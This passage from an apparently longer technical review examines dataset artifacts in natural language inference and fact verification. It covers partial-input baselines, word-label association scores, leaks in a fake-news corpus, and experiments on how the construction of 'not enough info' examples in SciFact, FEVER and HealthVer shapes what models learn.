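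The method has spread beyond NLI. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) lists similar results for argument reasoning, reading comprehension and fact verification. The method is still in use, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

### FEVER without the evidence

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) applied the baseline to claim verification by training BERT, a pretrained language model, to label FEVER claims without any evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy on a test set with three equally common labels, where guessing gives 33.3%. The best model that used evidence in their comparison reached 69.7%, and a weaker one reached only 52.1%.

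A high claim-only score can reflect knowledge of the world rather than flaws in the dataset. Someone who knows that Telemundo is a Spanish-language network needs no evidence to reject the claim that it broadcasts in English. BERT could have learned such facts in pretraining, since its training text included Wikipedia, the source of the FEVER claims. To estimate how much this knowledge contributes, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of an older model, InferSent. The version that started with word representations learned from a large collection of text, which carry some world knowledge, scored 57.3%. The version that started with random representations scored 54.1%. World knowledge therefore seems to explain only a small part of InferSent's score, though it may explain more of BERT's.

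*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) repeats the comparison with a newer model, RoBERTa. The claim-only score hardly changed, at 61.5%, while the score with both claim and evidence was 88.9%. The two papers' set-ups differ, but the evidence clearly helps a stronger model a lot. On Liar-Plus, a collection of fact-checked statements also used in the 2020 paper, RoBERTa scored lower with the accompanying text (20.5%) than on the claim alone (28.7%). That text is not really evidence for or against the claim, so the dataset does not test verification.

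The FEVER result is not inevitable either. FEVER's annotators altered true statements to produce false ones, whereas the claims in *AmbiFC* (2021) come from questions that people had asked because they wanted to know the answer. A claim-only BERT model scored 62.2% on AmbiFC, slightly more than on FEVER but only 1.7 points above the majority baseline of 60.5%. A claim-only score is therefore hard to interpret without the majority baseline.

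### Words associated with a label

A partial-input baseline shows how well the label can be predicted from the claim alone, but not which features make this possible. An auditor can find these features by counting how often each word or phrase occurs with each label. The simplest measure is *p*(*l* | *w*), the share of phrase *w*'s occurrences that are in claims with label *l*. It puts too much weight on rare phrases, because a phrase that occurs only once has a share of 100% for one label.

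Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI), which also takes frequency into account:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log( *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) ).

Here *p*(*w*, *l*) is the number of times the phrase occurs in claims with the label, divided by the number of occurrences of all phrases in the dataset, and *p*(*l*) is the share of all phrase occurrences that are in claims with the label. The logarithm is zero if the share of the phrase's own occurrences that are in claims with the label equals *p*(*l*), and negative if it is smaller.

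Suppose a dataset contains a million phrase occurrences, a fifth of them in refuted claims. One phrase occurs 10 times, always in refuted claims, so its LMI, using natural logarithms, is 0.00001 × log(1/0.2), or about 16 millionths. Another occurs 1,000 times, 830 of them in refuted claims, so its LMI is 0.00083 × log(0.83/0.2), or about 1,180 millionths. The second phrase is a less reliable cue, but a model can use it far more often. LMI thus ranks cues by how much they could help a model, whereas the z-statistic measures how unlikely a correlation is to be due to chance.

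The phrases with the highest LMI for refuted claims in FEVER are mostly negations. The table lists five of the top ten, including "to be".

| Phrase | LMI in training data (millionths) | Share refuted, training data | Share refuted, development data |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% | 96% |
| to be | 438 | 50% | 65% |

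Schuster and colleagues trace these phrases to the way annotators turned true claims into false ones. The cues are just as strong in the development data, which developers use for testing. Some of the increase there occurs because refuted claims make up a third of the development data but only about a fifth of the training data. "To be" is in the list mainly because it is common.

By contrast, PubMedQA claims containing "does not" are less likely to be labelled refuted, so the phrase would give a model trained on both collections conflicting signals about the label.

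Association scores work best alongside a partial-input baseline. Gururangan and colleagues found that even the words most closely tied to a label were not very frequent in NLI data. A classifier can still score well by combining many such weak cues, even if none looks serious when listed individually.

### Length, source and format

An auditor can also try to predict an example's label from metadata alone, such as its length, source or format. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that entailed hypotheses tend to be short because workers often wrote them by deleting words from the caption. Format can reveal the label even more directly, as in SciFact, where NEI claims have empty evidence fields.

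*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* audits an extreme case, a widely used corpus of "fake and real news" on which published classifiers routinely score above 98%. The corpus contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. The labelling rule therefore applies to whole outlets, and no outlet appears under both labels.

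Each article has a subject field, which is "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for genuine articles and one of six other values for fake ones. A classifier given only this field labelled every held-out article correctly.

The audit then removed the subject field and looked for other leaks, using a simple linear classifier based on the frequencies of words and word pairs. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and in 0.04% of the fake ones. The corpus also contained 6,251 duplicates, and with an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training set. Removing both leaks lowered the classifier's F1 score only from 0.994 to 0.981. (F1 combines two rates: the share of articles called fake that are fake, and the share of fake articles that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.)

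The remaining cues were too widespread to delete. The classifier still scored 0.926 after the audit removed the 1,000 words that influenced it most. Training on just 543 articles gave 0.933. The influential words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of news agencies, and "video", "featured" and "getty", which are typical of web pages with embedded pictures. These words reflect how publishers edit and format their articles, which does not show whether a particular article is true.

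The audit checked how far the style cues carry over by training classifiers on some subjects and testing them on others. Average precision is 1 when a model ranks every fake article above every genuine one, and it does not depend on the cut-off for calling an article fake. The best linear classifier's average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.948. Splitting the data by date, which many researchers consider a realistic test, lowered it only to 0.996, presumably because publishers kept the same style throughout the period.

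DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the linear classifier on the random split but worse on new subjects, where its average precision was 0.871. At its normal cut-off, it labelled almost all the articles on new subjects fake, for an F1 of 0.26. Validation did not reveal this problem, because the validation articles came from the training subjects, and its score on them was 0.9995. Its average precision on new subjects varied a good deal across five training runs but was always below the linear classifier's.

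Finally, the audit tested all three models on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The chance that a model ranked a random false statement above a random true one was between 54% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%. All three were less accurate than calling every statement true. This comparison is a little unfair, because the statements average 18 words and the news articles about 415. The classifier that uses only the subject field is much simpler evidence and runs in seconds.

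### Evidence copied from the claim

When a language model writes the labels, its instructions can also leave an artifact in the data. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for explaining why biomedical findings disagree. In its opening example, a threshold for antibiotic resistance works in Greek intensive-care units but misclassifies 30% of the resistant samples in a Thai study. The benchmark pairs such claims with the abstracts they come from. A language model supplied most of the labels, including the "evidence spans", which are the passages that support the rest of its answer.

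The instructions told this model to copy the spans word for word from the claims. A system can therefore score well by returning part of the claim, without using the abstracts at all. Hossain and colleagues compared several systems on 2,479 examples, measuring how closely each system's spans matched the reference spans:

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that returns parts of the claims | 0.87 |
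| Keyword search for the best sentence | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B language model | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B language model | 0.33 |

The language models also received the abstracts and would lose points for quoting a relevant sentence from one, so the table can make them look poor at finding evidence when it is read out of context. Hossain and colleagues disclose this copying rule and warn against treating the scores as a comparison of ability. A developer who did not know about the rule could easily choose the wrong system.

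They also checked for overlap between training and test data. In an earlier version of the benchmark, 93.6% of the test examples shared at least one abstract with the training set. When they rebuilt the split so that no abstract appeared in both sets, a trained model's F1 at recognising disagreements explained by context fell from 0.52 to 0.40. They attribute the drop to removing the shared abstracts. But the model's overall accuracy rose from 59% to 69%, so the two versions must differ in other ways too.

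### A cue that the model may not use

A model trained on the claim alone has to use whatever cues the claim contains, while one trained on both the claim and the evidence can compare the two texts.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full NLI models use these cues by splitting the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But a model that used only the same cues would have failed on all the hard examples, and some of those examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the artifacts.

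In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained two versions of RoBERTa on SNLI. The version given only the hypothesis reached 70% accuracy, and the version given both the premise and the hypothesis reached 91%. They then selected test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. For 300 of these examples, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct.

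One hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise describes a girl walking an ox in a green field, so the label is contradiction. In the edited premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. One researcher made the edits. The other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended labels, and the two sets of labels agreed well.

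A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer, which the edit has made wrong. RoBERTa, given both texts, was right on 76% to 90% of the edited examples for five of the six possible label changes, but on only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. Its average was about 73%. On another 300 examples from a related task, it was right about 75% of the time. A word-counting model that also received both texts was right on only 16% of the SNLI examples.

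RoBERTa was clearly using the premise. It is less certain whether the hypothesis still biased its predictions, since 73% is well below its usual 91%. The edited examples may be harder, but Srikanth and Rudinger attribute a cluster of confident mistakes to strong artifacts. Their conclusion is milder than their title: they call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but not that it is.

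Later work found that how much models rely on a predictive partial input depends on the dataset. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of models given only part of the input with how often full models changed their answers when one of the texts was replaced with text from an unrelated example. On MultiNLI, the hypothesis alone was highly predictive, and the full models changed their answers in only 47% to 82% of cases. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial inputs were at least as predictive, yet the models changed their answers more than 95% of the time. They also nearly always changed their answers on datasets where partial inputs predicted little. The strength of a cue in the data was therefore a poor guide to how much a model relied on it.

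### Shortcuts that need both texts

A low partial-input score is also easy to misread. It may only mean that the auditor's model was too weak to find a pattern, and no partial-input model can find one that involves both texts. Feng and colleagues constructed an example with six code words. One of A, C and E goes into the premise, one of B, D and F goes into the hypothesis, and the combination determines the label:

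| | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise contains A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise contains C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise contains E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once. If a dataset consists only of these nine pairs, a model that receives one text from each pair can do no better than guess, but a model that receives both can score 100% by memorising the table, without understanding either text.

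Feng and colleagues found a milder version in SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT model scored 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the model had got wrong. In one of these, adding "camera" led the model to correctly label the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. Similar training examples suggest that this worked because people in photo captions tend to smile at cameras. They count this as an artifact because the noun alone does not contradict the hypothesis, although a person might make the same guess.

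Designing a dataset to defeat partial-input models does not solve the problem either. The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, were selected to fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, given the full input, then solved the test easily.

The bridge dataset would also pass a claim-only audit. The supported and NEI pairs use the same claim, and the refuted claim differs only in a number that looks just as plausible. With equal numbers of each label, a claim-only model would score about 33% on new sentences, even though the word count is enough to label every pair correctly.

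Gururangan and colleagues found that in SNLI, the premise contained every word of the hypothesis for 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses but only 0.2% of the others. Feng and colleagues argue, however, that nobody could list every such pattern in advance.

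## Experiments that change how the labels are built

An audit can find a cue in a dataset, but finding out whether models learn it requires a training experiment. The most direct design is to make several versions of a dataset that differ only in how the examples for one label were built, train a model on each, and test every model on every version. In claim verification, much of this work concerns the NEI label because developers build its examples in many different ways.

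### Absent evidence and insufficient evidence

A claim that a certain drug lowers blood pressure can be correctly labelled NEI for two reasons. The evidence may be absent, in which case a program can assign the label by detecting the blank evidence field, without reading the claim. Or the evidence may be insufficient, for example if it reports only that the drug slows the heart, and then assigning the label requires comparing the evidence with the claim. If every NEI example in a dataset has a blank evidence field, the labels are correct, but a model trained on that dataset may never learn to recognise insufficient evidence.

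Even the meaning of the NEI label varies between datasets. According to the survey *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023), NEI in SciFact means that none of the candidate abstracts contains suitable evidence. In some other datasets, it means that relevant evidence exists but is inconclusive.

Thorne and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind when developing FEVER. They trained the same model with each of two substitutes for the missing NEI evidence, random sentences and sentences from the best-matching page. When the evaluation supplied the evidence, training on random sentences gave higher accuracy (88.0% against 80.8%). When the system had to find its own evidence, training on random sentences gave lower accuracy (50.4% against 52.1%), and the gap grew when an answer also had to cite correct evidence (23.5% against 32.6%). After training on random sentences, the model tended to treat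 related but uninformative search results as support or refutation.

### Five versions of one dataset

Qiu and colleagues turned this comparison into a test protocol called NEI-CAP. They attach a record to every NEI example of how they built it, and they never show this record to the model. Their main experiments use five versions of SciFact. Each version's test set has 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI pairs, and only the evidence in the NEI pairs changes between versions. No claim appears in both the training and test sets.

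| Version | Evidence in the NEI pairs | Average length (tokens) | Share of the claim's words in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A fixed or empty "no evidence" marker | 2 | under 1% |
| Position-biased | Sentences from predictable positions that do not settle the claim | about 22 | about 17% |
| Random | A passage about something else | 182 | 9% |
| Cited | Text from a cited abstract that does not settle the claim | about 212 | about 43% |
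| Near miss | A search result that shares many words with the claim but does not settle it | about 225 | about 54% |

Tokens are words or parts of words. The approximate figures are calculated from the published averages for whole test sets. By the same calculation, the evidence in supported and refuted pairs averages about 265 tokens and contains about two-thirds of the claim's words. A model can therefore identify the placeholder and position-biased pairs by length alone, and the random ones by their low overlap with the claim. The near misses come from BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query.

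Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, three times on each version with different random seeds. The table gives the average F1 for the NEI label.

| Trained on | Tested on placeholder | Position-biased | Random | Cited | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
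| Random | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.294 | 0.445 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.578 | 0.508 |
| Near miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.561 | 0.675 |

The model trained on placeholders did almost as well on position-biased evidence, which is also very short, as on placeholders, but failed completely on the three versions with long passages. It failed even when the passage was about an unrelated topic, which a person would find easy. This suggests that it had learned to label short evidence NEI. The model trained on random passages learned a different cue, the change of topic, which helped much less with related passages.

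Learning carried over much better from hard examples to easy ones. The model trained on near misses scored 0.725 on placeholders, higher than on near misses themselves. But it was not a good verifier overall. Its macro-F1, the average F1 across the three labels, was 0.529 on its own version, which implies an average F1 of about 0.46 for supported and refuted claims. That average is only about 0.29 for the model trained on cited passages.

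The drop in scores from placeholders to related evidence is very consistent. Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa and two similar models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, five times each on placeholders. All 15 runs scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on both the cited and near-miss versions. A simple word-frequency classifier did the same on a subset of FEVER.

They found the same drop on HoVer, a dataset whose claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles, where they made NEI pairs by removing one necessary fact. When they removed a supporting fact for the claim that Brett Herron's team competes in the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup, the model trained on placeholders still gave "supported" a probability of 98%. Nobody checked the HoVer pairs by hand, so some may still contain enough evidence.

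### Checking the hard cases by hand

Some benchmarks use hard NEI examples from the start. *Check-COVID* (2023) builds them by pairing a claim with a sentence from the cited abstract that the annotator did not choose as evidence. The sentence shares the claim's topic and many of its words, but it may still support or refute the claim.

To estimate how often such rules go wrong, Qiu and colleagues had two annotators judge 250 cited and near-miss candidates from SciFact. The annotators worked independently, without seeing the existing labels, the models' predictions or the construction method. They agreed on 94.4% of the labels and settled the rest together. They accepted 223 candidates (89.2%) as valid NEI examples. The evidence supported the claim in 5.6% of cases and refuted it in 5.2%, so about one in nine of these rule-made labels was wrong. This error rate is far lower than that of COVIDFact's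 automatic negations but high enough to affect a test score.

Of the 223 valid examples, 195 were hard, meaning that the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient. Only 54 of these were in the held-out test set. Because NEI is the right label for all 54, the main measure is recall, the share that the model labels NEI.

| DeBERTa trained on | Recall | Wrongly labelled supported | Wrongly labelled refuted |
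|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 0.691 | 0.142 | 0.167 |
| Cited | 0.679 | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| Random | 0.216 | 0.574 | 0.210 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.870 | 0.130 |
| Position-biased | 0.000 | 0.907 | 0.093 |

The test set is small but large enough to show this contrast. A score of 0 out of 54 is compatible with a true recall of at most 6.6%, while the 95% interval for near-miss training is 59% to 79%. The test set is too small to show which kinds of insufficient evidence are hardest, and the annotators often disagreed about the kinds.

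Qiu and colleagues describe the failure as high-confidence misclassification. After training on placeholders, the model gave the hard cases average probabilities of 1.3% for NEI, 54% for "supported" and 45% for "refuted", although it labelled 87% of them "supported". It therefore assigned a high probability to the evidence settling the claim, but often split that probability almost evenly between "supported" and "refuted".

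A model can also pass a hand-checked test by using a shortcut. Qiu and colleagues built another set of 114 valid hard cases from passages in the same document as the real evidence. These passages average 24 tokens, and the DeBERTa model trained on placeholders labelled 90% of them NEI. Their short length probably explains much of this success, though after the same training RoBERTa labelled only 53% of them NEI and SciBERT labelled none.

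### Mixing the constructions

Real training sets often contain several kinds of NEI example, so Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa on an easy mixture (placeholder, position-biased and random), a hard mixture (cited and near miss) and a balanced mixture of all five. Every column of the table except the last gives F1 for NEI.

| Training mixture | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random | Cited | Near miss | Recall on the 54 hard cases |
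|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.273 | 0.379 | 0.178 |
| Hard | 0.754 | 0.729 | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.662 | 0.770 |
| Balanced | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.915 |

Despite its variety, the easy mixture gave lower recall on the hard cases than random passages alone. The balanced mixture did best on the hard tests, although a gap of about 0.1 remained between the easy and hard versions. Part of its advantage may come from a larger training set, because each mixture combines several versions of the data.

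Training on hard NEI examples can also help a model that has to find its own evidence, a benefit that doesn't show up when the test supplies the relevant abstracts. For each SciFact training claim, Wadden and colleagues added 20 abstracts that a search system had ranked as similar to the claim but annotators had not marked as evidence. When the relevant abstracts were supplied, this training slightly lowered MULTIVERS's F1 for identifying support and refutation, from 83.7 to 79.9. When MULTIVERS had to search for the abstracts itself, the training raised its F1 from 52.5 to 72.5. Most of the improvement came from precision, the share of its "supported" and "refuted" verdicts that were correct, which rose from 39% to 74%.

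### A language model that unlearned the task

The models above learned verification mostly from a small dataset, but a large language model may recognise insufficient evidence without such training. Qiu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both zero-shot (from instructions alone) and after fine-tuning on each of three training sets. Each set had 831 examples, with the same supported and refuted pairs and the same number of NEI examples.

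| Fine-tuning data | F1 on placeholders | Average F1 on cited and near miss | Recall on the 54 hard cases | Both answers right in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.793 | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Placeholders only | 1.000 | 0.054 | 1.1% | 12.6% |
| Hard mixture | 0.920 | 0.834 | 90.0% | 65.3% |
| Balanced mixture | 0.955 | 0.817 | 85.6% | 65.4% |

The last column comes from 114 claims that each appear twice, once with the real evidence and once with insufficient evidence. A pair counts only if the model gives the right label both times.

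Before fine-tuning, Qwen recognised 52 of the 54 hard cases. Training on placeholders reduced this to an average of less than one across five runs, while the score on placeholders became perfect. A developer who tested only on placeholders would have thought the fine-tuning had succeeded.

Qwen's zero-shot recall slightly overstates its ability, because it chose NEI for 45.3% of all test examples when NEI was the correct label for only 34.5%. It rarely chose "refuted". After training on the balanced mixture, it chose NEI for 34.3%. Its recall on the hard cases fell, but it distinguished the three labels better. With the number of examples held constant, the balanced mixture did no better than the hard one on the hard tests.

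Qwen2.5-7B has about 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, so the experiment does not show how models with many more parameters would respond. Qiu and colleagues had also planned to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, but its answers depended too much on the order in which the prompt listed the labels.

### Blank evidence in SciFact

Qiu and colleagues chose placeholders as a deliberately extreme case. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026) describes a case where ordinary data preparation produced the same kind of shortcut by accident. Kumar fine-tuned three language models and BioLinkBERT, a smaller model pretrained on biomedical text, on 1,008 SciFact examples. The evidence field was empty in all 243 NEI examples, while every supported or refuted example contained evidence, with an average length of more than 200 characters. All four models then scored an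 F1 of 100% on NEI in the SciFact test set, where the NEI evidence fields were also empty.

This affects the paper's main comparison. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B beat GPT-4o, a much larger model that was not fine-tuned, by 88.4 to 85.6 in macro-F1. But its whole advantage came from NEI, where it scored 100 against 82.3. GPT-4o was slightly better on supported claims and nine points better on refuted ones.

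Kumar also credits fine-tuning with teaching models to rely on the evidence instead of prior knowledge. Given the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol" and no evidence, GPT-4o answered "refuted" and Mistral answered NEI. But a model that had learned only to label blank fields NEI would give the same answer as Mistral.

The blanks come from the way Kumar fed SciFact to the models. Kumar writes that SciFact assigns NEI when no cited evidence exists, but *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the dataset, describes a different procedure. All 1,409 claims have at least one cited abstract. For 516 of them, annotators read the cited abstracts and found nothing that settled the claim, so they marked no evidence sentences. Kumar used only the marked sentences as evidence, which left a blank for these claims. Kumar trained on 80% of the official training set, and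 80% of its 304 NEI claims is 243, which fits this explanation.

Other researchers have filled the field for NEI claims. Wadden, Lin and colleagues gave their own model the sentences from the cited abstract that were most similar to the claim. Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Claim Verification with Fine-Tuned NLI Models*, supplied the title and full abstract for every label, and two of their models scored 0.84 and 0.86 on the NEI class. The two 2026 papers are compatible because the evidence for the same SciFact claims can be absent or insufficient, depending on which text the developer passes to the model.

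The underlying problem was known before Kumar's paper, which calls the artifact previously unreported. Kumar may still be the first to report the number of blank fields and their effect on the scores. The FEVER experiment had shown in 2018 that the choice of substitute evidence mattered. Qiu and colleagues' paper, released in May 2026, a month before Kumar's, lists empty fields among the sources of shortcuts and reports the same kind of collapse on SciFact claims.

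### Testing the explanation on HealthVer

Kumar then tested the models on HealthVer, a set of health claims whose NEI examples contain related but inconclusive evidence. The SciFact-trained models' F1 for NEI fell from 100% to between 0.3% and 27.5%. BioLinkBERT labelled only one of the 727 NEI examples correctly and labelled 647 as supported. Kumar also trained models on 1,008 HealthVer examples and tested them on SciFact. Each cell below gives macro-F1 followed by F1 for NEI, in percent.

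| Model | HealthVer test, trained on HealthVer | HealthVer test, trained on SciFact | SciFact test, trained on SciFact | SciFact test, trained on HealthVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 62.4 / 76.6 | 31.5 / 0.3 | 87.5 / 100 | 53.3 / 67.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.1 / 71.3 | 36.0 / 8.0 | 86.4 / 100 | 59.2 / 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6 / 64.5 | 43.2 / 27.5 | 86.8 / 100 | 37.9 / 46.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2 / 62.7 | 44.4 / 20.1 | 88.4 / 100 | 69.3 / 74.3 |

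Mistral's macro-F1 halved when the model moved from SciFact to HealthVer but rose slightly, from 65.2 to 69.3, when it moved the other way. Kumar argues that domain shift, a difference in subject matter and style between the two datasets, would hurt models equally in both directions. Since the training sets were also the same size, Kumar rules out domain shift and concludes that the blank fields caused the drop.

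That comparison ignores how hard each test is. GPT-4o, which Kumar did not fine-tune on either dataset, scored 85.6 on SciFact and only 53.2 on HealthVer. A fairer measure compares each model with the same model trained on the test's own dataset. By this measure, Mistral lost 21 points on HealthVer when trained on SciFact, and 19 on SciFact when trained on HealthVer. The two losses were also similar for Phi-3-mini (29 and 27) and BioLinkBERT (31 and 34). But Qwen2.5-3B lost 10 points in the direction that Kumar describes as a collapse and 49 in the other.

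Other studies also suggest a domain shift. Wadden and colleagues trained MULTIVERS on each dataset and removed all NEI examples from the tests, so blank fields could not affect the test scores directly. Training on the other dataset lowered F1 by 15.7 points on HealthVer and 15.8 on SciFact, the symmetric pattern that Kumar says would indicate domain shift. Košprdić and colleagues' best model fell from 88% on SciFact to 48% on HealthVer, even though it had trained on full abstracts. HealthVer is harder, which probably explains some of that drop.

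The NEI scores support Kumar's explanation better. By the same measure, three of the four models lost more on NEI when trained on SciFact than when trained on HealthVer. The reverse test is easier, however, because SciFact's NEI fields are blank there as well, so it measures whether a model trained on inconclusive evidence can recognise absent evidence. Kumar's program also assigned NEI to any output it could not interpret, which could have raised the language models' scores on that label.

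Qiu and colleagues found the same asymmetry within SciFact, where the subject matter does not change. Training on near misses carried over to placeholders, but not the reverse. Blank fields can therefore cause the collapse on NEI without a domain shift, but Kumar's experiment cannot separate the two effects. Separating them would require training a model on SciFact twice, once with blank fields and once with text from the cited abstracts, and testing both versions on HealthVer.

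## Experiments that hide the rule or add clean labels

A developer who already has a rule-labelled training set can run an easier experiment than building several versions of a dataset. They keep the labels and delete the parts of the training text that triggered the rule. If the model had been learning the rule, it should now learn something else. The developer can also add some hand-checked labels, called clean labels, and see whether they correct the model where the rule was wrong.

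### Deleting the keywords

The simplest case is keyword labelling. The developer lists a few seed words for each category, and a rule gives each document the category whose seed words appear in it most often. In one set of newsgroup posts, "windows" is a seed word for the computer category, so the rule assigns a post about pointless car options, including power windows, to computers. A classifier can fit this wrong label by learning that "windows" means computers, which also fits the labels of nearly every other post containing the word.

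Without "windows", the classifier would have to associate computers with cruise control and rear-view mirrors. Other posts about cars contradict that association, so the classifier should have little confidence in the label. By contrast, a post about connecting serial devices to a Mac is still obviously about computers without the seed word "mac".

Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, used this difference to find wrong weak labels. They deleted from each document the seed words for its weak label and trained BERT on the remaining text. They then ranked the weak labels by BERT's confidence in them, kept the top half, and trained a classifier on the full text of those documents. Over five rounds, they added the classifier's most confident predictions on other documents to its training data.

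The table gives final accuracy on five sets of news articles and newsgroup posts. The last column is an upper bound that no developer could reach in practice, because it requires knowing which weak labels are correct.

| Dataset | Categories | Wrong weak labels | Seed words deleted | Random words deleted | Trained on correct weak labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 16% | 84.3% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
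| 20 Newsgroups, coarse | 5 | 13% | 86.4% | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| New York Times, coarse | 5 | 11% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 97.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups, fine | 17 | 26% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 81.1% |
| New York Times, fine | 26 | 32% | 81.7% | 84.6% | 96.5% |

On the coarse newsgroup categories, training on all the weak labels gave 80.1%, so deleting the seed words closed 60% of the gap to the ceiling. On the fine New York Times categories, selecting labels after deletion gave accuracy about 40 points higher than selecting them with an ordinary classifier. ClassKG, a more elaborate method that links keywords in a graph, still did better on four of the five datasets.

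A control experiment supports the explanation. Dong and colleagues took the same documents with their true labels and randomly flipped some of the labels, matching the keyword rule's overall error rate, its error rate in each category and how often it confused each pair of categories. An ordinary classifier's confidence then separated right labels from wrong ones well, without any deletion. As the theory of systematic errors would suggest, the classifier had trouble with the keyword rule's labels because a word predicted the errors, not because of how many errors there were.

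### Deleting words at random

Developers do not always know the seed words, for example when they inherit a dataset without its rules. Deleting most of the words at random can still remove them. Suppose a document has *s* seed words and *c* other words that indicate its true category, and each word is deleted with probability *p*. The chance of deleting every seed word and keeping at least one useful word is

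*pˢ* × (1 − *pᶜ*).

A typical AG News document has about 27 useful words, counting every word except very common ones. With one seed word, the best value of *p* is 0.88, which gives an 85% chance of success. The New York Times articles are much longer, and their best value is about 0.99, which leaves only around a dozen words of a typical article.

Random deletion might instead help because training on fragments can make a classifier more robust in general. To test this, Dong and colleagues deleted words at random but always kept the seed words. Results on both versions of 20 Newsgroups were much worse, even though keeping the seed words protected only one or two words per document. When they deleted all the seed words first, further random deletion helped only slightly. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from deleting the seed words, with a smaller contribution from general robustness.

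The method did not noticeably improve X-Class, which assigns labels by comparing the meaning of a document with the names of the categories. No particular word triggers such a label, so deletion has no clear target. The overlap pattern in the bridge dataset doesn't depend on any particular word either. If a developer randomly deleted half the words from both claim and evidence, the expected overlap would fall from 92% to 46% for the refuted pair, from 50% to 25% for the supported pair and from 17% to 8% for the NEI pair. The cue would be noisier, but the order of the three labels would stay the same.

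### Making the rule hard to recover

Developers choose keywords because they are good evidence, so deleting them from the text also discards useful information. *KnowMAN* (März, Asgari and colleagues, 2021) therefore weakens the rule's signal inside the model and leaves the text unchanged.

KnowMAN has three parts. A feature extractor turns the text into a list of numbers, called a representation. A classifier uses the representation to predict the weak label, and a discriminator uses it to predict which labelling rule produced that label. The discriminator trains separately to identify the rule. The extractor trains to minimise

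classifier's error − λ × discriminator's error.

The extractor therefore has to make the label easy to predict and the rule hard to identify. Suppose one spam rule looks for "subscribe" and another for "check out". A representation that records which phrase occurred helps the discriminator identify the rule, while one that records only that the comment is promotional helps the classifier without revealing which rule applied. At λ = 0 the discriminator has no effect on the extractor, and higher values remove more of the information about the rule.

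KnowMAN, with word frequencies as input, raised accuracy from 91% to 94% on YouTube spam comments and from 75% to 77% on film reviews, compared with the same model at λ = 0. On a third task, finding sentences that describe two people as married, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.35. The spam set was too small for a statistically significant result. The best λ differed between datasets, and März and colleagues recommend choosing it with validation data. *XPASC* (2022) uses KnowMAN to study how λ affects a model's reliance on its rules.

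KnowMAN needs several rules for each label. If a label has only one rule, identifying the label also identifies the rule, so the extractor cannot hide the rule and keep the label. The bridge dataset has three labels with one rule each, so the classifier and the discriminator would have the same task.

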